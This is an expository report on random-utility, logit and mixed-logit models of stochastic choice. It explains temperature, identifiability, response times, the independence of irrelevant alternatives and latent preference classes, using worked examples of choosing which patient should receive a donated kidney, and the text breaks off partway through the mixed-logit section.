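# Mixed-logit and random-utility models of noisy choice, and their use for ambiguous human preferences

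## Why choices are modelled as random

Random-utility models are statistical models of how people choose between a limited number of options. They assume that a person picks the option with the highest utility, a number representing how strongly the person favours it. Part of that number is random, so the model gives each option a probability of being chosen. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1920s to study judgements about weights and handwriting. Economists later used it to forecast choices such as how commuters travel, and researchers now fit the same models to surveys about who should get a donated organ or an intensive-care bed.

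Suppose two patients could use one donated kidney. Patient A is 35, has waited two years and would gain about 15 years of life from a transplant. Patient B is 60, has waited seven years and would gain about eight. Surgeons face such choices. Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, showed members of the public the records of real candidates. One list of ten people matched to a single kidney included a 43-year-old woman, who was predicted to wait six months for her next offer and had a 2% chance of dying before then, and a 72-year-old woman, who was predicted to wait 21 months and had an 18% chance. The 72-year-old got the transplant.

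A hundred people asked whether a kidney should go to Patient A or Patient B will probably disagree, and any one of them may answer differently a month later. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) notes that people often choose differently in apparently identical situations, even when very little time has passed. A theory in which each person always follows one fixed ranking cannot explain this.

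### From utility to probability

The choice set is the set of options on offer, here the two patients. Each option has attributes: age, years waited and expected benefit. An attribute's weight is how much one unit of it adds to or subtracts from utility. The simplest way to calculate utility is to multiply each attribute by its weight and add the results. This sum is the systematic utility, V.

Suppose someone gives a patient one point for each year of life gained and one point for each year waited, and subtracts a tenth of a point for each year of age. Patient A scores 15 + 2 − 3.5 = 13.5, and Patient B scores 8 + 7 − 6 = 9. If the weight on waiting doubles and the patients and other weights stay the same, Patient A scores 15.5 and Patient B scores 16. Patient B ranks higher whenever each year of waiting is worth more than 1.9 points.

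Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, use the same construction to value health states. They score each state on six criteria, including mobility and pain, and give each respondent their own positive weights, which sum to one. The weighted sum assumes that enough of one attribute can always make up for a lack of another, but some people may refuse that trade when a life is at stake. Neslo and Cooke accept that the analyst has to look for a better model where the sum fits badly.

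With V alone, a person with fixed weights would make the same choice every time. A random-utility model therefore adds a random term, written with the Greek letter epsilon:

U = V + ε

Each patient has a total utility U, and the person picks the patient whose U is higher. Patient A wins when V_A + ε_A is greater than V_B + ε_B. Moving the terms around gives an equivalent condition:

ε_B − ε_A < V_A − V_B

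The right side is Patient A's systematic lead, which is fixed once the weights are. The left side is the difference between two random terms. The probability that the person chooses Patient A is the probability that this difference is less than the lead.

If the random difference is equally likely to be −6, −2, 2 or 6, Patient A's 4.5-point lead under the original weights gives a 75% chance of being chosen, because three of the four values fall below 4.5. With the doubled weight on waiting, Patient A trails by half a point, and the probability drops to 50% because only −6 and −2 fall below −0.5. A bigger lead makes the choice more predictable. Only the lead matters, so adding ten points to both patients would not change the probabilities. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the field, the economist Daniel McFadden (1976) gives the condition for any number of options, which is that the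 chosen option's utility must exceed the utilities of all the others at once.

Real applications replace the four values with a smooth distribution. A bell curve gives the probit model, and a slightly lopsided curve gives the logit model, which most research on scarce medical care uses.

### Four sources of randomness

The algebra is the same whatever ε stands for, and it can stand for at least four things.

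One reason to model choices as random is that the analyst lacks some of the information behind them. The survey records age, waiting time and benefit, but a respondent may have assumed that the 35-year-old has small children. That respondent's choice looks random to the analyst only because the survey did not record the assumption.

People also disagree. If three quarters of the public value a year's waiting at less than 1.9 points, the rest value it at more, and everyone agrees on the other weights, 75% will choose Patient A, and each person would give the same answer tomorrow. Neslo and Cooke call the search for a group's one true utility function "a fool's errand" and think that a group has a distribution of utility functions instead.

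People also make slips. Someone who favours Patient A may misread a number, or get tired after twenty questions and click the wrong box. Calling this a slip assumes that there was a right answer by the person's own standards. Decades after his main work, McFadden conceded in Access Magazine that people are less consistent than simple economic theory suggests, and for convenience he classed most of the reasons as mistakes in perception.

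The remaining possibility is that the person's weights are unsettled. Somebody may care about both the seven years Patient B has waited and the 15 years Patient A stands to gain, but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If a year of waiting seems worth a point and a half on Monday and two and a half by Friday, the answer changes, though neither answer is a mistake. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built a theory on this idea in 1995. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga states the theory's central assumption that each individual has a set of preference orderings, each with a probability attached, and draws one at random for every decision.

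"Ambiguous preferences" will mean this last case, in which one person's preferences are unsettled because the criteria conflict and their weights are not fixed. Economists mostly use "ambiguity" for situations in which nobody can put a probability on the outcomes. If doctors could not say how likely the kidney was to survive in Patient B, that would be ambiguity in the economists' sense, and better medical data would reduce it. Ambiguous preferences can persist even when every medical fact is certain. In *Probabilising the consumer*, the historian of economics Lenfant (2018) similarly distinguishes the early theories of probabilistic choice, which dealt with options whose outcomes are sure, from theories of decision under uncertainty.

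### From Thurstone to McFadden

The older meaning of "ambiguity" in this field is closer to the one used here. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone began with a single observer who repeatedly compares the same two things, such as two samples of handwriting, and "is not consistent in his comparative judgments from one occasion to the next". Thurstone supposed that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a most common value. He called the spread of those impressions the discriminal dispersion, and an ambiguous stimulus was one with a large spread. He later described the dispersion in *The Measurement of Value* as a measure of a stimulus's "subjective ambiguity or stability".

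His law turns inconsistency into a measuring instrument. In its simplest form, where all spreads are equal and the fluctuations are independent, the distance between two samples on the scale of excellence is

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard bell curve that has below it the share of judgements favouring the first sample. If the observer prefers the first sample 76% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the samples lie one dispersion apart. An observer who never wavered would give no such measurement, only an order.

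Thurstone distinguished Case I of the law, in which one observer judges each pair many times, from Case II, in which each person in a group judges each pair once. He thought extending the law from Case I to Case II was usually safe in practice, provided the group was not "split in some curious way", with some judges biased towards a feature of the sample and others against it. Such a split may be a minor worry when people judge handwriting, but a public divided between people who put waiting time first and people who put medical benefit first is split in this way.

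Economists were slow to follow. Lenfant credits Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen with introducing a probability of preferring one thing to another in 1936, to allow for a consumer's hesitation, and finds that hardly any economists mentioned it before 1950. The next big step came from psychology in 1959, when R. Duncan Luce started from choice probabilities, without mentioning hidden impressions. His choice axiom, as McFadden summarises it, holds that the odds between two options stay the same when further options become available. It follows that every option has a positive scale value, and that the probability of choosing it is its value divided by the sum of the values of all available options. If Patient A has the value 3 and Patient B the value 1, people choosing between them pick Patient A three times in four.

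The economist Jacob Marschak brought the two lines together. In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959, printed in 1960), Block and Marschak proved that for any model of Luce's kind, there is a random-utility model that reproduces it. They also asked which patterns of choice a random-utility model can produce. No ranking of three patients, X, Y and Z, can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Each ranking therefore agrees with at most two of those statements, and the shares of people agreeing with them can total at most 200%. A survey that found 80% agreement with each would contradict the theory, because no mixture of rankings could produce a total of 240%.

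Even when choices pass the test, the analyst cannot tell how many people hold each ranking. Suppose half the public ranks the patients X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if people were spread equally over all six rankings. An analyst with only pairwise answers therefore cannot distinguish a public divided into two opposing groups from one with no pattern. McFadden's survey accordingly describes work on bounds, which narrow down the possible mixtures of rankings without identifying a single one.

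In work published in 1974, McFadden made all this usable by deriving the logit formula from a population of people who each maximise their utility, and by showing how to estimate the weights from data. He also changed what the randomness meant. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to his Nobel prize, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), contrasts psychologists, who saw individual choice as inherently probabilistic, with McFadden, who treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's lack of information. The Academy adds that economists mostly wanted to know what fraction of a population would choose each option. For a forecast of train passengers, it hardly matters whether 6% of commuters always take the train or all commuters take it 6% of the time, but the difference matters a good deal for a rule that decides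 who gets a kidney.

### Which source does a fitted model measure?

McFadden pointed out that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utility functions, from which the experimenter draws a new person each time. He saw this as an advantage because it let economists use Thurstone's model without giving up the assumption that people are rational. However, it also means that the same result can have two explanations. If 75 people in a hundred choose Patient A, there may be 75 firm supporters of Patient A and 25 firm supporters of Patient B, or a hundred people who each have a 75% probability of choosing Patient A. We cannot tell which is true from the mathematics alone, so we need the evidence on scarce medical care to answer the question.

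Asking everyone a second time separates these two cases. Firm supporters will give the same answer again. If a hundred people each draw their answer at random again, we would expect 37 or 38 to switch. Missing information will tend to look like firm disagreement in this test, because a respondent who assumed that Patient A has children probably still assumes it the second time.

Repeating a question does much less to separate slips from unsettled weights, since both make people switch. Easy questions help, such as a choice between Patient B and a Patient C who is identical except for having waited six years instead of seven. Anyone who counts waiting in a patient's favour at all, however unsteadily, should prefer Patient B. A slip can reverse that choice but changing weights cannot, so mistakes on such pairs give some idea of how often people slip. McFadden similarly notes that in models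 with both kinds of randomness, when tastes vary much more than the leftover noise, tastes govern choices between very different options and the noise governs choices between similar ones. One weakness of the method is that a person with perfectly settled weights who values Patients A and B almost equally will also switch often, because a tiny slip is enough to change the choice.

Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a pattern of choices that helps distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. In the kidney example, a respondent picks Patient A over Patient B half the time and over Patient C half the time, but always picks Patient B over Patient C. Someone who was truly indifferent between Patients A and B would have to favour Patient A over the slightly weaker Patient C. A respondent who picks Patient A only half the time in both cases seems to have no settled comparison between Patient A and the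 other two. Ok and Tserenjigmid class this as indecisiveness, which is close to what "ambiguous preferences" means here, although they treat the person's preferences as fixed but incomplete.

Even so, their tests can rule out explanations more easily than they can confirm them. Any model that gives every option some chance of being chosen automatically passes their test for indifference. Luce's model, which has the same form as the logit, also passes their test for experimentation, in which a person knows what is best but occasionally tries something else. A good fit is therefore compatible with more than one explanation of a person's choices. Marschak's earlier conditions on choice probabilities had a similar problem. According to Lenfant, they could not distinguish a person who wavers because they lack information about the options from one who finds the options equally desirable.

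Before fitting a model, analysts often have to decide whether inconsistent choices are slips or signs of unsettled preferences. Neslo and Cooke had respondents rank 17 health states in overlapping groups of five, so that some pairs came up twice, and classed anyone who reversed such a pair as inconsistent. They write that removing inconsistent respondents can produce better results. This is sound practice if the reversals are slips, but if they come from unsettled weights, it removes the people who feel the conflict between the criteria most and leaves a sample that looks more decided than the public is.

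## Theory: the logit model and its temperature

If the random difference between two patients has only four equally likely values, Patient A's chances can change only in jumps of 25 percentage points. The logit model removes the jumps by giving each patient's random term a Gumbel distribution, a smooth curve with one peak and a longer tail on the right. The probability that the term falls below a number x is

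F(x) = exp(−e^(−λx))

The sensitivity, λ, is a positive number that sets the width of the distribution of the random terms. A high λ makes the distribution narrow, so the random terms are usually small and systematic utility determines most choices. The temperature, τ, is 1/λ.

Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, motivates the Gumbel curve by supposing that people judge each option by the best of many outcomes they can imagine. The statistics of extreme values then leads to a small family of curves, and the Gumbel is the member that gives simple formulas. Convenience probably explains its popularity better than this argument does. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, write that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the random terms should follow the Gumbel curve.

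### From Gumbel errors to the logit formula

The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* lists the three assumptions behind the derivation. The random terms of different options are independent, each follows a Gumbel distribution, and all have the same spread.

Take a list of J patients and ask how likely Patient i is to come out on top. Suppose for a moment that Patient i's random term has the value t. Patient i then beats Patient j if

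ε_j < V_i − V_j + t

and the formula for F puts the probability of this at exp(−e^(−λ(V_i − V_j + t))). Because the random terms are independent, the probability that Patient i beats every rival is the product of these expressions. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, which gives

exp(−e^(−λt) · Σ e^(−λ(V_i − V_j))), with the sum running over the rivals.

In fact t could be anything, so the next step is to average over its possible values. The Gumbel density, which gives each value its weight in the average, is λe^(−λt) · exp(−e^(−λt)). Its second factor is exactly what Patient i would add to the sum as a rival of itself, since V_i − V_i is zero. The sum can therefore run over all J patients. Calling this full sum S, the average is

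P(i) = ∫ λe^(−λt) · exp(−S·e^(−λt)) dt

Writing s for e^(−λt) turns this into the integral of e^(−Ss) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by e^(λV_i) gives the logit formula:

P(i) = exp(λV_i) / Σ exp(λV_j)

Each patient has a positive score, exp(λV), and the probability of choosing a patient is that patient's share of the total. Under the original weights, Patient A has a systematic utility of 13.5 and Patient B has 9. Patient C, who is identical to Patient B but has waited six years instead of seven, has 8. If λ is 0.5, the scores are about 854, 90 and 55, and the probabilities are 85.5%, 9.0% and 5.5%.

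Matějka and McKay trace this result to unpublished work by Holman and Marley, which Luce and Suppes reported in 1965. McFadden showed the converse, that independent random terms sharing one distribution produce the logit formula only if that distribution is the Gumbel, which his survey calls the Weibull. An analyst who fits a logit as a random-utility model with such errors therefore assumes that they follow a Gumbel distribution.

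### Two patients and one temperature

With two patients, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(λV_A) leaves

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(V_A − V_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, proposed for paired comparisons in 1952. Rodríguez derives it directly from the random terms. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms follows a logistic distribution, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve, which gives ordinary logistic regression. The odds of choosing Patient A over Patient B are exp(λ(V_A − V_B)), so each one-point increase in V_A − V_B multiplies the odds by e^λ.

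Each random term has variance π²/(6λ²) and standard deviation about 1.28/λ. The table shows how this noise affects a one-point lead and Patient A's lead of 4.5 points.

| λ | τ | Standard deviation of each random term | Probability of choosing a patient who leads by 1 point | Probability with a lead of 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.57 | 62% | 90% |
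| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 73% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 95% | over 99.99% |

As λ falls towards zero, the random terms dominate and the probability of choosing each of the J options approaches 1/J. As λ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the option with the highest systematic utility approaches 1, or is split equally if several options tie for highest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences identifies this limit with the traditional economic model, in which people always choose what is best for them.

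The term "temperature" comes from physics. The logit has the same form as the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which describes how likely a physical system is to be in states of different energy. A hot system is spread over many states, and it settles into the lowest-energy state as it cools. Symbols vary between fields, which makes papers harder to compare. Where this report writes τ, Betancourt writes σ and Matějka and McKay write λ. The Academy writes σ for this report's λ.

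The probability is most sensitive to a change in an attribute when the decision is close. Suppose λ is 1 and two patients are level. If one of them turns out to have waited a year longer, the other's probability drops from 50% to 27%. If Patient B, who trails Patient A by 4.5 points, turns out to have waited the extra year, Patient A's probability drops only from 98.9% to 97.1%. *Discrete choice models* gives a rule of thumb for small changes, which is that one unit of an attribute can add at most a quarter of the attribute's weight to the probability when λ is 1.

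### Why choices alone cannot reveal λ

Sensitivity appears in the formula only as a multiplier of utility, and utility is a weighted sum of attributes. For a patient with attributes x and weights β,

λV = λ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃) = (λβ₁)x₁ + (λβ₂)x₂ + (λβ₃)x₃

Multiplying every weight by a positive number c and dividing λ by c leaves each product λβ unchanged, so every choice probability also stays the same, for every possible set of patients. The choices therefore identify only the products, and two people with different weights and different sensitivities can produce identical data, however many questions they answer.

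In the kidney example, the weights on benefit, waiting and age were 1, 1 and −0.1. With λ at 0.5, people choose Patient A over Patient B 90% of the time. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.05 with λ at 1 also give 90%. Compared with the second combination, the first describes someone who cares twice as much about these factors but chooses more erratically.

Analysts deal with this by setting λ to 1. Each weight their software reports is then the product of the underlying weight and the sensitivity. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, warns that a parameter can exist without being identifiable. Setting λ to 1 is a choice of units, like measuring distance in miles, and is not evidence that people's actual sensitivity is 1.

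Comparing the estimated weights of two groups can mislead. Suppose transplant doctors and members of the public have the same weights, 1, 1 and −0.1, but the doctors answer with a λ of 1 and the public with a λ of 0.5. The estimated weight on waiting time would be 1 for the doctors and 0.5 for the public. The public's estimate is lower only because their answers are noisier, but a reader could easily conclude that they care half as much about waiting time.

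Ratios of weights avoid the problem, because λ multiplies both and cancels:

λβ₁ / λβ₂ = β₁ / β₂

In both groups, one year of waiting is worth ten years of age. *Discrete choice models* uses the same calculation to value travel time. If an hour's travel has a weight of 1.5 and a dollar has a weight of 0.05, an hour is worth 1.5/0.05 = $30. Doubling λ would change the reported weights to 3 and 0.10 but leave the value at $30. A raw weight therefore means very little by itself, and the useful findings of a logit study on who should get a kidney are the exchange rates between criteria.

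### Testing whether two groups differ in sensitivity

An analyst cannot estimate the absolute value of λ, but can estimate the ratio of λ between two groups by assuming that they share at least one weight. If doctors and the public value a year's waiting equally, a reported weight of 1 for doctors and 0.5 for the public means that the doctors' λ is twice as high. Without a shared weight, the analyst cannot separate a difference in λ from a difference in what the groups value.

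Swait and Louviere proposed a test in 1993 for checking whether two groups share the same weights before comparing their λ. The analyst fits a model to each group separately, then fits a joint model that gives the groups the same weights but lets λ differ. If the joint model fits much worse, the weights must differ by more than a common multiplier, and the test ends. If it fits about as well, the analyst also forces λ to be the same in both groups. A clear loss of fit at this step is evidence that the groups share their weights but differ in sensitivity. Both steps judge the loss by a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed choices are under the two models.

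The doctors and the public above would pass the first step and fail the second, because halving the doctors' weights gives the public's exactly. If the public's reported weights were instead 0.5 on benefit, 1 on waiting and −0.05 on age, no single multiplier would turn the doctors' weights into the public's. The public would then put relatively more weight on waiting than the doctors do, whatever its sensitivity.

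Researchers also use tests of this kind to decide whether they can combine survey answers with records of real decisions. Helveston et al., in *Pooling SP and RP Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, found that the likelihood-ratio test can wrongly reject combining them when the real decisions cover only a few choice sets. If weights and sensitivity both vary from person to person, as a mixed logit allows, even models with separate terms for the two may fail to tell them apart, as Hess and Rose warn (cited by Davis, Burton and Kragt).

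### What response times add

The time a person takes to answer also gives information that the answer alone does not. Psychologists usually model response time with the drift-diffusion model. Someone comparing Patients A and B gathers evidence, and the running total drifts towards the patient they favour at a speed v, which equals the utility gap, while random noise pushes the total up and down. The person chooses Patient A when the total reaches a boundary b and Patient B when it reaches −b. A more cautious person has a larger b, so they need more evidence before they choose.

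Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, note that this model reduces to the logit when the analyst ignores response times. The probability of choosing Patient A is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), so 2b corresponds to λ. Suppose two respondents both choose Patient A 73% of the time, which means 2bv is 1 for both. The first has a boundary b of 1 and a gap v of 0.5. The second is more cautious and has a weaker preference, with a boundary of 2 and a gap of 0.25. The average response time is b/v multiplied by the difference between the two choice probabilities. The first respondent therefore takes 0.9 on average and the second takes 3.7, about four times as long.

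Echenique, Fallah and Jordan tested their method on data from an experiment on intertemporal choice (trade-offs between earlier and later rewards). They fitted the model to 100 of each participant's choices and predicted another 40, getting 6% wrong on average. Using response times gave better predictions than fitting a model to choices alone, and higher estimates of how much participants valued later rewards.

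That method needs many answers from each person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to anonymous respondents who answer only once. Respondents can have different utility gaps but share the same unknown boundary. The method estimates the boundary mainly from the fastest responses, then uses it to work out the average gap. On simulated data and on the earlier intertemporal-choice data, it matched a method that was given the boundary in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased.

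Both methods need assumptions to separate λ from utility. Assuming a shared boundary amounts to assuming a shared temperature, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, so it rules out that some respondents choose more consistently than others. The drift-diffusion model also sets the noise in the evidence to the same level for everyone. Someone with noisier evidence and a proportionally larger gap and boundary would make the same choices at the same speed.

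In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) ask how much response times can show if the analyst assumes almost nothing about the noise. They start from the point that choices alone then show nothing about a person's preferences, not even which option they prefer. For example, someone's utility gap between Patients A and B might be +1 on 60% of occasions and −3 on the other 40%. This person would choose Patient A 60% of the time, yet the average gap is −0.6, in favour of Patient B. The logit excludes this case only because it assumes that the random difference is symmetrical.

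Response times can reveal such lopsided noise, because people decide faster when the utility gap is wide. The person in the example would choose Patient B quickly and Patient A slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if Patient A is chosen with probability p above one half, and the choices of Patient B are not too fast, then Patient A has the higher average utility. Specifically, by any given time, the share of Patient B choices already made must be at most p/(1 − p) times the share of Patient A choices already made. If p is 60%, the multiple is 1.5. Data from a logit model always pass this test, so checking never rules out a preference inferred from choice frequencies when the logit model is correct.

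These results depend on response time being a good guide to how strong a preference is. Psychologists have a lot of evidence that it is in simple tasks, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. But *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to estimate preference strength, describes the relationship as complex. Comparing two medical records takes a lot of reading, so a slow answer may only mean that one record was longer.

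Asking people how sure they are is a weaker alternative to timing them. People tend to feel surer when the gap between the patients is wide and when their own judgement is steady, so a confidence rating probably reflects λ and utility together, as the choices do. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, since one person's "very sure" may be another's "fairly sure".

### Four readings of sensitivity

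Even a perfect estimate of λ would not show why choices look noisy. If the random terms stand for missing information, as McFadden assumed, λ is low when the survey leaves out much of what affects people's choices. Recording more of it should raise λ, even if people are no more consistent than before. Disagreement between people also keeps λ finite. If 75 people always choose Patient A and 25 always choose Patient B, a logit fitted to their pooled choices gives odds of three to one for Patient A.

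Other researchers treat λ as a personal trait. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view that some consumers' choices are more random than others', with all of a person's weights scaled up or down together. Under this interpretation, a low λ suggests carelessness or fatigue, but the formula alone does not justify discounting that person's answers, because someone who cares little about any of the criteria produces the same low product of λ and the weights.

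Matějka and McKay derive the logit from the cost of paying attention, with no Gumbel errors at all. Their decision-maker has fixed preferences but does not know how good each option is, and can find out more at a price. The price is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which works out roughly as a fixed fee for every yes-or-no question. A decision-maker who buys information in the best possible way chooses option i with probability

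P(i) = P⁰(i)·exp(v_i/τ) / Σ P⁰(j)·exp(v_j/τ)

Here v is the option's true value, τ is how much value the person gives up per unit of information, and P⁰(i) is how often the person would choose option i on average, before learning anything about the case at hand. If the options look the same at first, the P⁰ terms cancel and leave the ordinary logit. Otherwise, choices lean toward the options that looked better at first. Suppose a doctor's expectations make P⁰ 80% for Patient A and 20% for Patient B, but Patient B is really the better choice by one point. With τ at 1, the doctor chooses Patient B only 40% of the time, compared with 73% if the two had looked alike.

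On this account, if every difference in value doubles, the doctor studies the files more closely, and the choices become as sharp as if information took half as much effort to acquire. An anonymous survey about imaginary patients might therefore produce noisier answers than decisions about real ones, even from the same people. Unlike any random-utility model, the general version of this model also allows an added option to make an existing one more likely to be chosen, because the new option can give the person a reason to look more closely.

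Time can play a similar role. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, study a logit whose temperature falls as the person gets more time to decide. With no time, the choice depends only on initial bias, and with unlimited time the person always picks one of the best options. In their example, a person chooses between several square barcodes, each made up of 441 black or white squares, and wins one euro for every black square in the chosen code. Someone with a few seconds might check four squares in each code and often pick the wrong one, while someone with all day could count all the black squares.

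In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, somebody else sets the deadline, as happens to a triage nurse, and more time leads to better choices. This is consistent with the finding that slow answers indicate a narrow gap between the options, because in the drift-diffusion model people decide for themselves when to stop, and they take longer when the options are close.

The barcodes and the options in Matějka and McKay's model both have a correct answer, and people choose inconsistently because they don't yet know what they would prefer with full information. This could describe a respondent who skims the patients' records, but it fits less well for someone who has read every line and still has no fixed trade-off between a year of waiting and a year of life. More time and better information should make the first respondent consistent but may do little for the second. Repeating the questions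 after giving people longer to think would therefore provide some evidence about which kind of inconsistency they showed.

### Luce's axiom and the red bus

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state Luce's choice axiom as a rule about narrowing down a list. If Patient A is under 40, the probability of choosing Patient A from a list of ten must equal the probability of choosing someone under 40 from that list, multiplied by the probability of choosing Patient A from the under-40s alone. The same must hold for every other way of narrowing the list. If each option also has some chance of being chosen over any other in a pair, Luce's theorem shows that the probabilities must have the logit form. Luce's scale values are exp(λV), so a patient with a scale value of 3 has a λV about 1.1 higher than a patient with a scale value of 1.

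Economists usually meet the axiom as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. In the logit formula the probabilities of Patients A and B have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(λ(V_A − V_B))

The odds between Patients A and B do not depend on Patient C. When C was on the list and λ was 0.5, A and B had probabilities of 85.5% and 9.0%. If C drops out, these rise to 90.5% and 9.5%, and the odds stay at about 9.5 to 1. This is convenient for organ allocation, where the list of matching patients differs for every organ, because an analyst can calculate probabilities for any list from the same scores. It also means that if people favour A over B by three to one and B over C by two to one, they should favour A over C by six to one, which pairwise surveys can check.

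IIA fails when some options are close substitutes. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. In the best-known version, half of all commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. Under IIA, the odds between the car and the blue bus must stay at one to one. The odds between the two buses are also one to one, because nobody cares about the colour. Each option must therefore have a probability of one third, which means that adding the red bus would make a third of drivers switch to the bus. Common sense suggests that half of commuters would still drive and a quarter would take each bus.

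Betancourt works through the example for any starting odds of r to one in favour of the car. Adding the second bus should leave the share of commuters who drive at r/(r + 1), but IIA cuts it to r/(r + 2). He notes that the lower figure could be right if the second bus shortened the wait or freed up seats.

The same thing can happen when people choose who should get a kidney. Suppose half of respondents choose Patient A for the expected benefit and half choose Patient B for the seven years of waiting. Patient D, with the same record as Patient B, then joins the list. The logit predicts that support for Patient A will fall to a third. But if the even split arose because half the public firmly prioritizes benefit and half firmly prioritizes waiting time, Patient A should keep half the support, and Patients B and D should get a quarter each.

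The outcome would help show where the randomness comes from. Slips that affect each patient independently would give Patient D a separate chance of winning, as the logit predicts. Unsettled weights would not, because a respondent who leans towards waiting time on a given day favours both B and D that day, and one who leans towards benefit favours neither. If Patient A's share holds steady when Patient D joins the list, the weights are probably varying, though the result cannot show whether they vary between people or within them. The effort of paying attention could also explain a steady share, because the decision-maker in Matějka and McKay's model ignores an option that they already know to be a duplicate.

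Jerry Hausman and McFadden devised a formal test of IIA in 1984. It compares the weights estimated from the full set of options with those estimated after leaving some options out. If IIA holds, the two sets of weights should differ only by chance. Betancourt points out that choices from a single fixed list cannot show how people switch when the list changes, so a survey that always offers the same options cannot test the assumption.

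The problem extends beyond colour and duplicates. McFadden's survey calls a model "simply scalable" if its probabilities depend only on each option's average utility, and not on how similar the options are. The logit is such a model, so a one-point lead in utility has the same effect whatever produces it. When λ is 1, the logit gives Patient B a 73% chance of being chosen over Patient C, who differs only in having waited a year less. It also gives Patient A a 73% chance against a 60-year-old who has waited seven years and would gain 11.5 years of life. People are surely more consistent in the first comparison, which involves no trade-off, than in the second, which sets youth and benefit against waiting time.

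McFadden concluded that useful extensions of Luce's model must give up simple scalability. His example was a choice between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Someone who definitely prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other, because the same taste for animals or machines governs both comparisons. A model can reproduce this if the weights vary and each draw of the weights applies to every option.

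## Theory: mixed logit and variation in preferences

A mixed logit is a logit in which the weights vary. Each set of weights is a draw from the mixing distribution, and anyone who draws a high weight on waiting favours all the patients who have waited long. Given a draw, the ordinary logit formula holds. The analyst cannot see which weights someone drew, and therefore averages the formula over all the possible draws:

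P(i) = ∫ L(i | β) f(β | θ) dβ

L(i | β) is the logit probability of choosing Patient i given the weights β, and f determines how much each possible β counts in the average. The parameters θ, such as a mean and standard deviation, describe the mixing distribution. As in the plain logit, only the product of the weights and the sensitivity λ affects choices, so λ is 1 below unless stated otherwise.

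McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace the model to two papers of 1980, one by Boyd and Mellman and one by Cardell and Dunbar. If the weights can take only a few values, the integral becomes a sum and the model is a latent class model:

P(i) = Σ s_c L(i | β_c)

Here s_c is the share of the public in class c, and β_c is the set of weights that everyone in that class uses.

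### A public divided in two

In the kidney example, Patient A's lead over Patient B is 9.5 − 5w, where w is the number of points a year of waiting is worth. Suppose half the public sets w at 1.1 and the other half at 2.5, and they agree on everything else. Patient A then leads by 4 points for the half that cares less about waiting (the benefit group) and trails by 3 for the other half (the waiting group).

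The benefit group chooses Patient A 98.2% of the time and the waiting group 4.7% of the time, an average of 51%. A plain logit uses the same gap for everybody, and a gap of 0.06 points produces 51%. An analyst who fitted it would conclude that these people hardly mind which patient gets the kidney, although nearly all of them have a clear favourite.

The two models also predict different results when Patient D, the duplicate of Patient B, joins the list. Under the plain logit, Patient A's share drops from 51% to 35%. Under the mixed logit it drops only to 49%, because Patient D takes votes almost entirely from Patient B.

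The formula shows why IIA no longer holds. Write S(β) for the sum of exp(β·x) over all the patients on the list. The odds between Patients A and B are then

P(A) / P(B) = ∫ [exp(β·x_A) / S(β)] f(β) dβ ÷ ∫ [exp(β·x_B) / S(β)] f(β) dβ

S cancels in the plain logit, but here it sits inside both integrals and varies with β, so adding a patient can change the odds. IIA still holds within each group, however, and adding Patient D lowers the benefit group's support for Patient A from 98.2% to 96.5%. The more of the randomness comes from the weights, the closer the model gets to the common-sense answer about duplicates.

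### One person's series of answers

Most surveys ask each person several questions. If the weights stay the same from one question to the next, the probability of a whole series of answers is

P(i₁, …, i_T) = ∫ L(i₁ | β) × … × L(i_T | β) f(β | θ) dβ

The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the answers under each set of weights, then averages the products across the sets. If the two groups above are asked the same question twice, members of the benefit group repeat their answer 96.5% of the time and members of the waiting group 91.0%, or about 94% overall. The plain logit predicts 50%, because it treats the two answers as independent and the options as almost equally likely each time.

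Now suppose that nobody belongs to a group. Each person draws w afresh at every question, getting 1.1 half the time and 2.5 the other half. The averaging then comes before the multiplying:

P(i₁, …, i_T) = ∫ L(i₁ | β) f(β | θ) dβ × … × ∫ L(i_T | β) f(β | θ) dβ

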